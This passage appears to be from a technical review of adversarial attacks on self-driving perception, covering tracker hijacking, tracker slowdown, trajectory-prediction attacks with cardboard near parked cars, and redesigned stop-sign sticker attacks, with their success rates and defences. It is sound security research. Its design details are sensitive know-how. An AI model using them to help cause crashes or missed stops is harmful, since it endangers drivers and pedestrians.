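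In the CARLA simulator, a walker controlled using knowledge of how the SORT tracker works transferred its identity in all 100 runs of each of three scenarios. Two of the scenarios used a vehicle's camera, with pedestrians walking either across the vehicle's path or alongside it. The same paths also worked against five other trackers, with success rates between 45% and 93%. These simulations used exact bounding boxes, which no real detector produces.

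The rates fell when people performed simplified versions of the movements in front of real cameras. For the driving scenarios, Wang, Man and colleagues mounted a camera on the bonnet of a car in an empty parking lot and made 40 attempts per scenario. The table gives the results when both people wore similar clothes. The control is the rate at which the tracker exchanged two people's identities when their paths crossed without an attack.

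| Tracker | Crossing in front: attack / control | Walking alongside: attack / control |
|---|---|---|
| SORT | 37.5% / 16% | 30% / 15% |
| ByteTrack | 37.5% / 16% | 20% / 10% |
| OC-SORT | 35% / 10% | 40% / 5% |
| Deep OC-SORT | 30% / 12% | 45% / 20% |
| BoT-SORT | 37.5% / 10% | 20% / 5% |
| StrongSORT | 0% / 0% | 15% / 0% |

The movements clearly increased the number of identity exchanges, but SORT also exchanged identities in about one in six ordinary crossings, so a driving system that uses such a tracker must already cope with this error. StrongSORT made no exchanges when people wore different colours. Printed patches, by contrast, had a 97.5% success rate, which suggests that StrongSORT's defences work much better against a change of movement than against a false box.

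Wang, Man and colleagues analysed the recordings afterwards and didn't connect a planner. They measured how often the tracker confused two people, but not whether a vehicle would have braked for the wrong one.

### Attacks that slow the tracker down

An attacker can slow the tracker by filling the image with false detections, and a correct track is of little use if it arrives late. Matching time rises with the number of tracks multiplied by the number of new boxes, and false detections increase both. Detectors usually limit the number of boxes they return, which weakens attacks that target the detector alone, but the tracker also keeps tracks it has recently lost. If the detector can return N boxes per frame and lost tracks are kept for R frames, up to R × N tracks may accumulate.

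In *SlowTrack*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed an attack to reach that limit. It makes false boxes appear in one part of the image for long enough to create tracks, then moves to another part and returns before the tracker deletes the first tracks. With SORT on a graphics card that some driving systems use, the time to process a frame rose 51-fold, from about 21 to 1,082 milliseconds. The stronger of two earlier attacks on the detector alone reached 411 milliseconds. At 30 mph, a vehicle travels 14.5 m in 1,082 milliseconds, almost its minimum braking distance of 15 m at 6 m/s².

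In simulations with Apollo and LGSVL, the attack caused a crash in 95% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for the earlier attacks and none without an attack. (The paper's introduction gives 70%, but the individual results average 95%.) The simulations covered two scenarios, a vehicle changing lanes and a junction with stop signs, with ten runs for each combination of scenario, tracker and attack.

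The crash rates don't rise with the measured delays, though. An earlier attack delayed the tracker BoT-SORT by more than three seconds and caused crashes in 50% of runs, while *SlowTrack* delayed ByteTrack by only 0.6 seconds and caused crashes in 85%. Ma and colleagues inserted a model of the delay into Apollo instead of running the attacked video through it, so the crash rates also depend on how they built that model. The evidence that the tracker can be slowed is stronger than the evidence for the 95% figure.

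That attack altered whole video frames almost imperceptibly. In a preliminary digital test, a patch slowed the system even more. *SlowPerception* (2024) tested the idea on scenes filmed with a camera that imitated normal driving, slowing down and turning. The average delay was 2.5 seconds, with 1,918 tracks in memory. Again, the video was recorded beforehand, so the vehicle's response could not affect the attack.

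Stricter detection thresholds reduced the number of false tracks in *SlowTrack* but didn't stop the attack. A fixed limit on the number of tracks would bound the delay, but false tracks could then take the place of real ones.

### Trackers that learn to follow objects

Some recent trackers have such a limit. They replace the Kalman filter and the matching rules with a neural network that carries a set of vectors, called track queries, from frame to frame. Each query encodes how one object looks and moves, and the network updates it with every new image. These trackers have no explicit velocity for a false box to change.

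Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, tested five of these trackers with existing attacks and two of their own, called FADE. One FADE attack fills the limited set of queries with persistent false tracks. The other corrupts the stored history of real tracks, so the network no longer connects an object with its past. The table gives HOTA, the combined score for detection and consistent identities, on MOT20, a benchmark of dense pedestrian crowds.

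| Tracker | No attack | Hijacking | More damaging FADE attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 55.1 | 43.6 | 40.4 |
| MOTRv2 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 29.6 |
| MeMOTR | 69.6 | 57.2 | 37.7 |
| Samba | 62.5 | 54.7 | 46.9 |
| CO-MOT | 64.3 | 57.7 | 33.4 |

Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that attacks designed for conventional trackers are not effective against learned ones. The result for MOTRv2 fits that conclusion, since it lost barely a point to hijacking, but MOTR and MeMOTR lost 11 and 12 points. On MOT17, a less crowded benchmark, hijacking damaged MOTR almost as much as the new attacks did. A hijacker also needs the tracker to lose only one track completely, which may lower HOTA only slightly because the score combines results for every pedestrian in a video.

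The new attacks aren't always better than simple ones either. Against MOTRv2 on MOT20, an older method that floods the detector with false boxes reduced HOTA to 29.3, slightly below the new attack's 29.6 in the table. The new approach had a large advantage against MeMOTR, which has a long-term memory. Flooding left MeMOTR's HOTA at 62.5, while corrupting the memory reduced it to 37.7.

Learned memory can also prolong an error without a counter like R. When Bouzidi and colleagues attacked a single frame, MeMOTR dropped every track in the next frame and began to create new ones only 15 frames after the attack, although the images in between were clean. A conventional tracker with H = 4 would have returned a detected object to its output after four frames. This result comes from one sequence, so it doesn't show how often such delays occur.

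These attacks edited the whole image. Bouzidi and colleagues also simulated interference with the camera, using sound that blurs the picture or electromagnetic signals that add coloured stripes. The blur reduced MOTR's HOTA on MOT20 from 55.1 to 36.2, while most of the other trackers lost five to eight points. The researchers didn't test real interference or any driving system, and MOT20 shows dense crowds of pedestrians, which are very different from traffic.

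### Checking whether a track makes sense

One way to defend a tracker is to filter the image before the detector processes it. Ma and colleagues tried five filters against *ControlLoc*. A strong median blur stopped some of the attacks, but it also made the detector less accurate on ordinary scenes.

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) points out that driving systems traditionally predict an object's class and its track independently. It proposes another defence, PercepGuard, which checks whether the two are consistent. If a patch makes the detector label a pedestrian as a car, the person still moves like a pedestrian, and PercepGuard detects the mismatch. In real-world tests with patches shown on screens or by projectors, it detected 96% of attacks on average.

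That figure applies to attacks that change an object's class, but a hijacked car keeps its class. From a distance, its false track resembles a car changing lanes. A defence against hijacking has to test whether this particular movement is possible.

The car's apparent motion in the example at the start of this section is not physically possible. If the car is 1.8 m wide, each pixel represents 2.25 cm, and the first false box gives the car a sideways speed of 4 m/s within a thirtieth of a second. That is an acceleration of about 120 m/s², more than ten times what a road car can achieve. But ordinary detection errors also produce impossible accelerations. A box misplaced by three pixels implies 18 m/s², so the check must tolerate some noise.

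An attacker who knows this can use smaller shifts. With steps of five pixels instead of 20, the track in the example separates after six frames instead of three. The defender could look for errors that all point the same way, but six random errors in a row do so fairly often. For 20 tracked objects at 30 frames per second, a test of direction alone would raise about nine false alarms per second. Combining the size and direction of errors over more frames would reduce the false alarms but delay the warning, and a hijack takes only a fraction of a second.

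In *VOGUES*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) proposed a check that uses more of the image, estimating an object's component parts to validate the tracker's output. An attacker must therefore keep the parts consistent as well as move the box. They found that attacks adapted to this defence needed perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier work on tracking. This figure shows that the attack is harder, but it doesn't measure how often the defence detects attacks. Needing a stronger perturbation is also more of an obstacle for faint noise or projected light than for a printed patch, which can already use any colour a printer can produce.

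AdvTraj is hard to detect with any of these checks, because the attacker is a real person, moves like one and does not alter the image. Wang, Man and colleagues suggest adding depth from LiDAR or several cameras, which could separate two people whose boxes overlap in the image. They also suggest tuning the tracker to expect sudden changes of speed, but warn that this could cause more identity errors in normal traffic.

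Detecting a false track doesn't restore the correct one. If a check rejects the track of a hijacked car, the tracker still needs H detections before it outputs a track for the real car again, and the planner has to choose an action in the meantime. Braking as a precaution would be reasonable in a move-out attack, where a real car is ahead. In a move-in attack, it would produce the unnecessary stop the attacker wanted.

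## From a wrong track to a wrong plan

A displaced track affects the driving only if it changes the vehicle's plan. The planner relies on trajectory prediction, which uses each tracked object's recent positions, velocities and headings. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2022) tests predictors that use two to three seconds of history to forecast the next three to six seconds. The planner looks for a path that avoids both the objects' current positions and their predicted ones.

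### Why direction and timing matter

Suppose an autonomous vehicle is driving at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) in the middle of its lane, and a car is parked at the roadside ahead. Both are 1.8 m wide and their centre lines are 3 m apart, so the vehicle would pass with 1.2 m to spare. The tracker wrongly gives the parked car a sideways velocity of 0.6 m/s towards the lane, which is slower than walking pace. If the predictor assumes constant velocity, the predicted gap closes after two seconds. The vehicle needs three seconds to reach the car from 40 m away. By then, the forecast puts the car 0.6 m into the vehicle's path, so the planner has to brake or steer around it.

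| Error in the parked car's track | Distance to the car | Forecast sideways shift on arrival | Forecast gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s towards the lane | 40 m | 1.8 m | none (0.6 m overlap) |
| 0.6 m/s away from the lane | 40 m | 1.8 m | 3.0 m |
| 0.6 m/s towards the lane | 20 m | 0.9 m | 0.3 m |
| Position wrong by 0.6 m towards the lane, no false velocity | 40 m | 0.6 m | 0.6 m |

The same velocity error is harmless if it points away from the lane. It may also be harmless if the vehicle is only 20 m away, because it will pass before the forecast closes the gap. However, a planner with a safety margin of half a metre would still react in the second case.

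A very small displacement can produce such a velocity. If the software calculated velocity from two positions a tenth of a second apart, an error of 6 cm would add 0.6 m/s, which would shift the forecast position by 1.8 m after three seconds. A Kalman filter treats only part of a jump as velocity, but a hijacked track can still easily exceed 0.6 m/s. In the worked example of hijacking, a single false box gave the car's track a velocity of 4 m/s.

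The usual measure of forecasting accuracy, average displacement error (ADE), does not capture these differences. It is the mean distance between the forecast and true positions, so it is the same for the first two rows of the table. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore also measured how far forecasts deviated left, right, forwards and backwards. In their attack, the attacker drives a car near the autonomous vehicle at ordinary speeds and accelerations, along a path that is never more than 1 m from a normal one. This raised the prediction error by about 150% across ten combinations of predictor and dataset.

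In 62.2% of the attacks, the forecast's average error was more than half a lane width (about 1.85 m). If the error grows steadily, an average of 1.85 m means an error of about 3.7 m, a full lane width, at the end of the forecast. An error that large is a reasonable sign that the planner might react, but it doesn't establish a conflict, since the forecast may have moved into a lane that the autonomous vehicle will never use.

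### What the forecast depends on

*Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars* (Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues, 2024) found that two widely studied predictors, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, do not discount a single bad frame, even though they receive several seconds of history. When the researchers disturbed each input in turn and recorded how much the ADE rose, nearly all the sensitivity was to the most recent position and velocity.

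The cause is partly geometric. Trajectron++ uses the latest position and velocity to start a motion model, and AgentFormer uses the latest state to convert its forecast from relative to absolute coordinates, so an error in the starting point shifts the whole forecast. When Gibson and colleagues disturbed the rest of the history but left Trajectron++'s starting point intact, the error rose by a median of 83.4%, about the same as when they disturbed the map (85.5%).

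These percentages are hard to relate to a real attack because the disturbances were so large. Each was half of the input's range in the dataset, or 40 m for position and 15 m/s for velocity. The ranking of the inputs is more informative than the size of the effects.

*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern using a measure more closely related to driving, the average distance between a parked car's forecast path and the autonomous vehicle's planned path. This distance was 6.3 m without an attack. Disturbing only the latest of five frames reduced it to 2.7 m with Trajectron++ and 3.9 m with AgentFormer. Disturbing one of the three oldest frames left it at 5.8 m or more with AgentFormer.

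Gibson and colleagues also showed that both predictors are sensitive to small changes in their map image. This image is a drawing of the road layout, not a camera picture, so an attacker could not change it by putting a sticker on a car. In one scene, a perturbation of 0.025 per pixel value, on a scale with a range of 1, raised Trajectron++'s error from 1.34 m to 4.79 m.

The planning test used a scene in which the autonomous vehicle follows another car at 17.6 m/s (39 mph). The planner chooses positions as close as possible to the goal while staying on the road and at least 15 m from the forecast position of the car ahead. Changing the map image or setting the latest velocity to zero caused the planner to command an immediate stop.

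The velocity result is relevant to attacks on tracking because a corrupted track supplies a wrong velocity. The map result is much less relevant to subtle attacks, since the perturbation in the planning example had a size of 20, which is 800 times the one that Gibson and colleagues call undetectable. The simple planner also exaggerates the stop, because it limits the distance between successive positions but not the deceleration. The planned vehicle halts from one step to the next, while a real vehicle braking at 6 m/s² would need 26 m to stop.

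Older frames have less influence on a forecast, but a predictor may still need them to produce one. In a proof-of-concept experiment, Zhang, Luo and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle". After half a second, the tracker had discarded the original track, and the new one was too short for Trajectron++ to use. The detector still reported an object in the right place, but the car no longer had a forecast. This is a single example, and the result depends on how the tracker handles labels and how much history the predictor requires.

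### Cardboard beside a parked car

Lou and colleagues ran the most direct physical test of the parked-car problem. They placed small objects near a parked car so that the extra LiDAR reflections changed the bounding box around it. The box usually moved by less than 1 m, but its heading sometimes reversed. They wanted the predictor to forecast that the car would pull out into the autonomous vehicle's path.

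The attack is difficult mainly because most wrong forecasts are harmless. In an early trial, randomly placed objects made the predictor forecast movement, but in a direction that posed no threat. Lou and colleagues therefore searched for disturbances that brought the forecast close to the vehicle's planned path. They aimed to create the error when the vehicle reached one point on the road, because the latest frame matters most. This made the attack less sensitive to the vehicle's speed, which determines where the earlier frames were recorded.

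They first simulated the attack on 100 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, using a pipeline they had assembled from published models. The attacker knew all the models and could query them while preparing the attack. When the attacker used 2,000 queries, the parked car's forecast path crossed the vehicle's planned path in 63% of cases. The paper calls this the collision rate, but no vehicle crashed, in simulation or otherwise, and a planner that receives such a forecast will normally try to avoid the predicted collision.

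Lou and colleagues also found that, with 100 queries, more than half of 400 planned paths changed enough to count as sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change. The threshold for sudden braking or acceleration was a difference of 2 m along the road. This is lenient, because slowing by 0.44 m/s² for three seconds puts a vehicle 2 m behind its original plan. The threshold for a lane change was 1 m sideways, less than a third of the width of a typical lane.

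For the road test, they put two A3-sized pieces of cardboard near a parked Tesla and drove past it in a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR. They counted a trial as successful if the planned path changed by more than 1 m on average.

| Condition | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Calculated positions, 5 km/h | 9 of 10 |
| Calculated positions, 10 km/h | 9 of 10 |
| Random positions, car parked on the left | 0 of 5 |
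| Random positions, car parked on the right | 0 of 5 |
| Cardboard moved by 0.1 m, 5 km/h | 3 of 5 |
| Cardboard moved by 0.3 m, 5 km/h | 1 of 5 |
| Vehicle's path 1 m further left, 5 km/h | 2 of 5 |
| Vehicle's path 1 m further right, 5 km/h | 3 of 5 |

The comparison with random positions is good evidence that the calculated positions caused the effect. But the attack was fragile. Moving the cardboard by 30 cm made it fail in most trials, and moving the vehicle by 1 m made it fail in about half. Ordinary drivers vary their lane position by less than 1 m on a straight road, but an attacker cannot rely on that.

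The road test was also open-loop. Lou and colleagues recorded the LiDAR data during each drive and ran the driving software on it afterwards, so the car didn't brake when the software planned an emergency stop. The speeds were low as well. At 10 km/h, a car braking at 6 m/s² stops in about 0.6 m, so a false alarm would have very different consequences on a fast road.

Lou and colleagues tested a simple plausibility check that flagged changes of heading a real vehicle could not make, such as a parked car turning around between two frames, and replaced them with physically possible ones. The check detected 44.5% of the 400 attacked scenes and cut the rate of crossing paths from 40% to 25%. Running the detector five times with random parts of the network switched off cut the rate to 18% but took much more computation. PercepGuard, which checks whether an object moves like others of its class,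 detected only four of the 400 attacks, because the parked car was still labelled as a car.

### Keeping a forecast wrong

A planner typically recalculates its path many times per second, so one wrong forecast has little time to affect the vehicle. If the planner runs ten times per second and commands braking at 6 m/s², a single wrong plan slows the vehicle by 0.6 m/s. To stop it from 30 mph, the planner would have to repeat that command for 2.2 seconds. Lou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that once the vehicle has passed the chosen point, the disturbed frame becomes part of the history and normal driving may resume.

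Zhang, Hu and colleagues designed a version of their attack to distort several predictions in a row. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, those experiments showed that keeping the forecast wrong over six frames was substantially harder than making it wrong in one. In recordings with two frames per second, six frames span 2.5 seconds.

The limit on displacement explains part of the difficulty. A car that seems to move sideways at 0.6 m/s for 2.5 seconds must appear 1.5 m further across by the end. If every position must lie within 1 m of a normal path, a car that starts on that path reaches the limit after 1.7 seconds. An attacker can gain room by first moving the car to the opposite side of the path, but forecasts made during that movement will tend to point the wrong way for the attack. The adversarial paths in the study changed acceleration frequently, which is rare in normal driving.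 Zhang, Hu and colleagues used this difference in their defences, and a combination of smoothing and training on disturbed paths reduced the error under attack by 28%.

Tracker hijacking avoids the limit because a track that has separated from the real car no longer has to stay near it. A hijacked track can therefore supply a consistent false velocity for many frames, even though the detector made errors in only a few.

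### Safeguards in Apollo

Researchers often build a test pipeline by connecting a published detector, tracker and predictor. Zhang, Luo and colleagues warn that production software contains additional rules that can change the outcome. They describe three in Baidu Apollo:

- Apollo smooths an object's path before forecasting, which weakens the effect of a single displaced position.
- It uses the type of neural predictor that earlier studies attacked only when the object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Elsewhere, lane information dominates the forecast.
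- It may make no forecast for an object that is barely moving.

In the worked example, any of these could remove the conflict. With no forecast, the parked car stays where the detector reports it. With a lane-based forecast, a small sideways velocity has little effect unless it leads the software to predict a lane change.

In Lou and colleagues' attack, forecasting the parked car's movement turned a small detection error into a large one. Zhang, Luo and colleagues conclude that Apollo would not make this forecast. If so, Apollo's rate could be far lower than the 63% found for the assembled pipeline. However, they base this conclusion on Apollo's design, and their proof-of-concept experiments used other software.

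The safeguard also leaves two ways for an attack to affect the plan. First, the planner still receives the parked car's current position. Shifting the car's box by 1 m would reduce the 1.2 m gap in the example to 0.2 m, which could make the vehicle slow down or move over. Second, Apollo uses its own estimate of a car's speed to decide whether the car is moving. If an attack gives the track a high enough false speed for long enough, Apollo may forecast motion for the parked car.

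In simulations with *ControlLoc*, hijacking the track of a parked car made Apollo stop unnecessarily in most runs. Apollo's rules did not prevent the vehicle from reacting to a track that had moved into its lane, though they may be effective against small, brief disturbances.

### Crashes despite good perception scores

The parked-car attack tests how the planner responds to disturbed sensor data. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) instead looked for the smallest errors in the list of detected objects that would make a planner crash, without asking how an attacker might cause them.

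They tested two planners in the CARLA simulator. The first computes an optimal path, and its test scenarios were overtaking a stationary car and turning left and right at a junction. The second follows a fixed path and adjusts its speed to the traffic using the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for car following. Both planners received tracked objects from a Kalman-filter tracker, which created a track after one detection and deleted it after one second without a detection. The search treated the planners as black boxes and used only the car's driving behavior.

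To measure the quality of the detections, Sadeghi and colleagues used the nuScenes detection score (NDS). Half of it reflects how reliably the detector finds objects, and the other half reflects errors in the boxes, such as position and orientation. They also defined a variant, NDS-t, that penalises long gaps:

NDS-t = (NDS + 1 − L) / 2

L is the longest continuous gap in detection, as a fraction of the object's whole track. A perfect detector scores 1. If a car is visible for 20 seconds and the detector misses it for one second, L is 0.05, which lowers the score by only 0.025, whether the gap falls in an empty stretch of the drive or just before a collision.

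The search adapts the boundary attack, which fools an image classifier with a large change and then shrinks that change while the classifier remains fooled. Sadeghi and colleagues first hid each vehicle for an entire run to find which ones caused a collision when missing. For each of these, they shortened the gap by repeated halving until it was about as short as it could be while still causing a collision. For example, if hiding a car from 2 seconds into the run causes a crash but hiding it from 6 seconds does not, the next run hides it from 4 seconds.

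A random search then replaced some of the missed detections with slightly misplaced ones, keeping a change only if the score rose and the vehicle still crashed. The table compares the shortest gaps before and after they were refined for NDS-t.

| Planner and task | Missed / correct detections, shortest gap | Missed / correct detections, refined | Mean position error, refined | NDS-t, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
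| Car following: steady traffic | 172 / 293 | 63 / 410 | 0.55 m | 0.88 |
| Car following: lead car overtakes | 69 / 613 | 35 / 674 | 0.05 m | 0.98 |
| Optimising: overtaking | 63 / 278 | 2 / 339 | 0.21 m | 0.97 |
| Optimising: right turn | 70 / 747 | 6 / 807 | 0.14 m | 0.98 |
| Optimising: left turn | 48 / 330 | 1 / 383 | 0.12 m | 0.97 |

In the left turn, the vehicle crashed although the detector missed the other cars only once in 384 opportunities. A tracker easily bridges one missed detection, so small errors in position and orientation must have been the main cause of the crash. These errors were concentrated when the vehicle was close to the car it hit. In some cases, the search misled the tracker by shifting groups of detections step by step, much as hijacking does, although it had no instruction to attack the tracker.

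Most of the refined errors scored better than 99% of the results that BEVFusion, a leading camera-LiDAR detector, produced on real recordings. A high perception score therefore doesn't guarantee a safe plan, even when the score accounts for the length of gaps. The exception was steady car following, where the search still needed many missed detections, perhaps because the vehicle only had to adjust its speed.

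The simulation was partly closed-loop. The vehicle's own path responded to the errors, but the other cars followed fixed paths and could not react to the vehicle. Sadeghi and colleagues say the fixed paths made very little difference in these scenarios, which involved little interaction between the cars.

### Could an attacker reach these errors through a camera?

Sadeghi and colleagues then randomly changed the errors they had found, switching some detections on or off and adding noise to the positions. The share of runs that ended in a crash fell quickly, while the perception scores stayed high for longer. They describe the harmful errors as relatively isolated, meaning that most similar errors with similar scores do not cause a crash.

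This makes it harder for an attacker to reproduce one of these crashes with a patch. The search wrote each car's position directly into the list of objects, but a patch has to produce the same positions through a detector while distance, angle and light change from frame to frame. If small random changes are enough to prevent the crash, this uncontrolled variation probably is too. The search could also repeat the same scene many times with every other car following the same path, while an attacker on a road gets one attempt in traffic that won't repeat.

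But the isolation is partly a product of the search, which is designed to find the smallest error that still causes a crash. It therefore ends at the edge of the harmful region, where a slight change can make the crash disappear. An attacker has no reason to stay near that edge, because they gain nothing from keeping the perception score high. The search began with a much cruder error, hiding a vehicle for the entire run, and that also caused a crash. The finding therefore casts doubt on attacks that need precise, barely measurable errors, but not on a patch that hides a car for several seconds or hijacks its track.

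Because such cases are isolated, developers can easily miss them in random testing. Sadeghi and colleagues had tuned their system until it completed 100 runs per scenario with typical random errors and no collisions. Even if those runs had been an independent test, zero collisions in 100 would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. Under a statistical model of BEVFusion's errors, the harmful sequences were also fairly likely. This doesn't mean that crashes are likely, because their total probability depends on how many such sequences exist, which they could not calculate.

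### Measuring errors by their effect on the plan

A planner-centred metric addresses the weakness of perception scores by comparing two plans, one computed from the true objects and one from the detected objects. Sadeghi and colleagues cite earlier work by Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) that evaluates detections through their effect on a planner at a single point in time. If pₖ is the planned position at step k with correct information, and p̃ₖ is the planned position with the error, a simple version over T steps is:

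planning error = (1/T) Σ ‖p̃ₖ − pₖ‖

In the parked-car example, this would be zero for the false velocity that points away from the lane, provided the planner ignores the car with or without the error. It would be large for the false velocity that points towards the lane, because the planner would brake. ADE gives both errors the same value.

Lou and colleagues used this kind of metric under attack and called it planning-response error. The error reached 2.2 m in their simulations with 2,000 queries. In the tests with 100 queries, their heading check cut the error by 24%, from 1.51 m to 1.15 m, and the rate of crossing paths by 38%. The defence therefore looks somewhat weaker when judged by the plan, because a forecast can change the plan by coming close to the planned path without crossing it.

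*AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) also compared the two kinds of metric. The researchers generated realistic driving paths for another car to mislead the predictor. The attack raised general measures of prediction error by more than 50% and planning-aware measures by more than 37%. These percentages have different baselines, so the gap between them is a poor measure of how much of the error was harmless. More usefully, the researchers ran simulations in which the attack made the autonomous vehicle leave the road or hit other vehicles.

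The same approach can test a defence. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a predictor on adversarial examples and further variations of the training data. Its performance improved by 46% on attacked inputs and worsened by 3% on clean ones. When they connected it to a planner, it significantly reduced severe accidents, such as collisions and driving off the road. The reduction in accidents is more convincing than the 46% improvement alone, which could have come from correcting forecasts that never affected the vehicle.

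Planner-centred metrics also have limits. Their results depend on the planner, so an error that scores zero with one planner may cause hard braking with another that keeps a larger safety margin. The size of a change in the plan doesn't determine how dangerous it is, since moving 1 m sideways is harmless on an empty road but not beside a cyclist. Comparing plans at one moment also cannot show how long the vehicle would follow the wrong one, because that requires the planner to keep driving in a closed loop.

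## Detection attacks on stop signs and pedestrians in a closed driving loop

Researchers have to let the planner keep driving to find out whether a wrong plan lasts long enough to matter. Stop signs are the simplest case because they involve almost no trajectory prediction, and the car either stops at the line or crosses it.

Shen and colleagues ran stop-sign attacks in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting to demonstrate PASS, a simulation platform they built for such tests. The results for the detector often contradicted the results for the car. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022), from the same laboratory, then presented a pilot study as a conference poster, *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving*. Neither of the two attacks they tried affected the driving at common speeds. Wang and colleagues published the full study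 in 2023. They tested more attacks, explained why the attacks failed and redesigned them so that most succeeded.

### From printed signs to a simulated drive

Wang and colleagues looked for the most effective published attack on each of four detectors (YOLO v2, v3 and v5, and Faster R-CNN). They used RP2, the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues, and two later attacks, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None of the original teams could supply source code, so Wang's team reproduced RP2 and FTE themselves and printed SIB from sign images that its developers had shared. To check their reproduction, they repeated the outdoor sticker test and measured a success rate of 61.0%, close to the original 63.5%.

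They printed the signs at full size and filmed them with a phone on sunny days. Earlier tests had moved the camera straight towards the sign and imitated other viewing angles by rotating it. Here the sign stood at the roadside and the camera moved along the lane, as it would on a car. They filmed from 45 m away, the braking distance for speeds above 50 mph, to 4 m, where the stop line leaves the camera's view. They divided this distance into eight 5 m ranges and a 1 m range nearest the sign, and measured the detection rate in each from at least 400 frames.

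The LGSVL simulation then used the measured rates. In each simulated frame, the software started with the sign's true position and randomly deleted it at the rate measured for that distance. For example, if the detector had missed the real sign in 60% of frames at some distance, the software deleted 60% of the detections there. The tracker, the Apollo planner and the controllers received the remaining detections, and the car could brake in response. This method includes the effects of real ink, sunlight and lenses in a closed loop without putting anyone at risk, but the detector never processes the simulated images.

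Each combination of attack, detector and speed had ten runs from different starting positions. The speeds were 25, 30 and 35 mph. 25 mph is a common limit at junctions with stop signs, and 35 mph is the usual limit on city streets.

### Why the original attacks had no effect

The car never crossed the line in the runs that Wang and colleagues report for the five attack-detector pairs. The table compares each detector's miss rates for the attacked sign and a clean one. The clean-sign figures are averages of the published detection rates over the same nine ranges.

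| Detector | Attack | Attacked sign missed | Clean sign missed | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | RP2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 4.8 |
| YOLO v3 | SIB | 53.1% | 44.5% | 8.6 |
| YOLO v3 | FTE | 53.3% | 44.5% | 8.8 |
| YOLO v5 | FTE | 41.0% | 26.0% | 15.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 5.2% | 0% | 5.2 |

Most of the apparent success of attacks on the YOLO detectors comes from objects that were too far away to be detected even without an attack. RP2 on YOLO v2 had the highest success rate, but it raised the miss rate by less than five percentage points compared with no attack.

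The attack's remaining effect was mostly at the wrong distances to keep the car from stopping at the line. With a deceleration of 6 m/s², the minimum braking distance (v²/2a) is 10.4 m from 25 mph, 15.0 m from 30 mph and 20.4 m from 35 mph. To stop at the line, the car must have a track of the sign before it is this close to the line.

Wang and colleagues give the example of SIB against YOLO v3 at 30 mph. The attack cut the detection rate from 80% to 38% between 20 and 25 m, but the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 m, the last stretch before the car had to brake. The tracker therefore established a track in time. FTE followed the same pattern against YOLO v5, which found the attacked sign in 88% of frames between 20 and 25 m, where a car at 35 mph has to decide whether to brake.

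RP2 had its clearest effect close to the sign. Between 4 and 5 m, YOLO v2 missed the attacked sign in 42% of frames and never missed the clean one, but even a car at 25 mph cannot stop in that distance. Between 10 and 20 m, YOLO v2 detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one.

The YOLO v2 result needs a qualification because two of the paper's tables are inconsistent. The first shows no violations with a clean sign for any detector at any of the three speeds. A later table, which according to the text includes only cases where the clean sign caused no violations, omits YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. This implies that the car sometimes ran the clean sign in the omitted cases.

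The detection rates support the later table. YOLO v2 never detected the clean sign beyond 20 m, so a car at 35 mph could not have detected it in time. At 30 mph, the car would have had to rely on detections between 15 and 20 m, where the rate was 31%. If those three combinations of detector and speed are excluded, the finding of no violations covers 11 of the 15 combinations of attack, detector and speed, and the attack with the highest component-level rate was tested fairly only at 25 mph.

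### Moving the errors to the distances that matter

Wang and colleagues traced the failures to two assumptions in the original designs. The first concerns how large the sign looks to the camera. Its width in pixels, s, is inversely proportional to its distance D:

s = Lf / D

L is the sign's real width and f is the focal length expressed in pixels. If the car travels at constant speed v and its camera records η frames per second, the number of frames per pixel of apparent width is:

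ηLf / (v s²)

As a car approaches a stop sign, the sign appears small in most frames. Suppose it is 30 pixels wide at 40 m, 60 pixels at 20 m and 120 pixels at 10 m. The car covers 20 m while the sign grows by the first 30 pixels, but only 10 m while it grows by the next 60. At constant speed, each pixel of growth therefore takes four times as many frames in the first stretch as in the second. Earlier attacks were designed as if all sizes were equally common.

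The second assumption was that every distance matters equally. The designers had picked a range of apparent sign sizes without considering where the car must brake or how far away the detector can see a clean sign. A wide range makes an effective pattern harder to design, because the same pattern has to work on very different images. In a separate test, entirely in simulation, a version of RP2 designed for a wide range of sizes worked in 99% of frames between 4 and 5 m but in at most 6% between 5 and 20 m. A version designed only for smaller sizes worked in 7% of frames between 4 and 5 m, 68% between 10 and 15 m and 81% between 15 and 20 m. The attacker loses nothing by giving up the last few metres, because by then the car can no longer stop in time.

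The redesigned attack, SysAdv, corrects both assumptions and can be combined with existing attacks. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the car crossed the stop line, with each correction alone and with both.

| Detector, attack and speed | Original | Realistic sizes only | Critical distances only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, RP2, 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLO v3, FTE, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
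| YOLO v3, FTE, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| YOLO v5, FTE, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| YOLO v5, FTE, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5, FTE, 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 0% | 20% | 28% | 70% |

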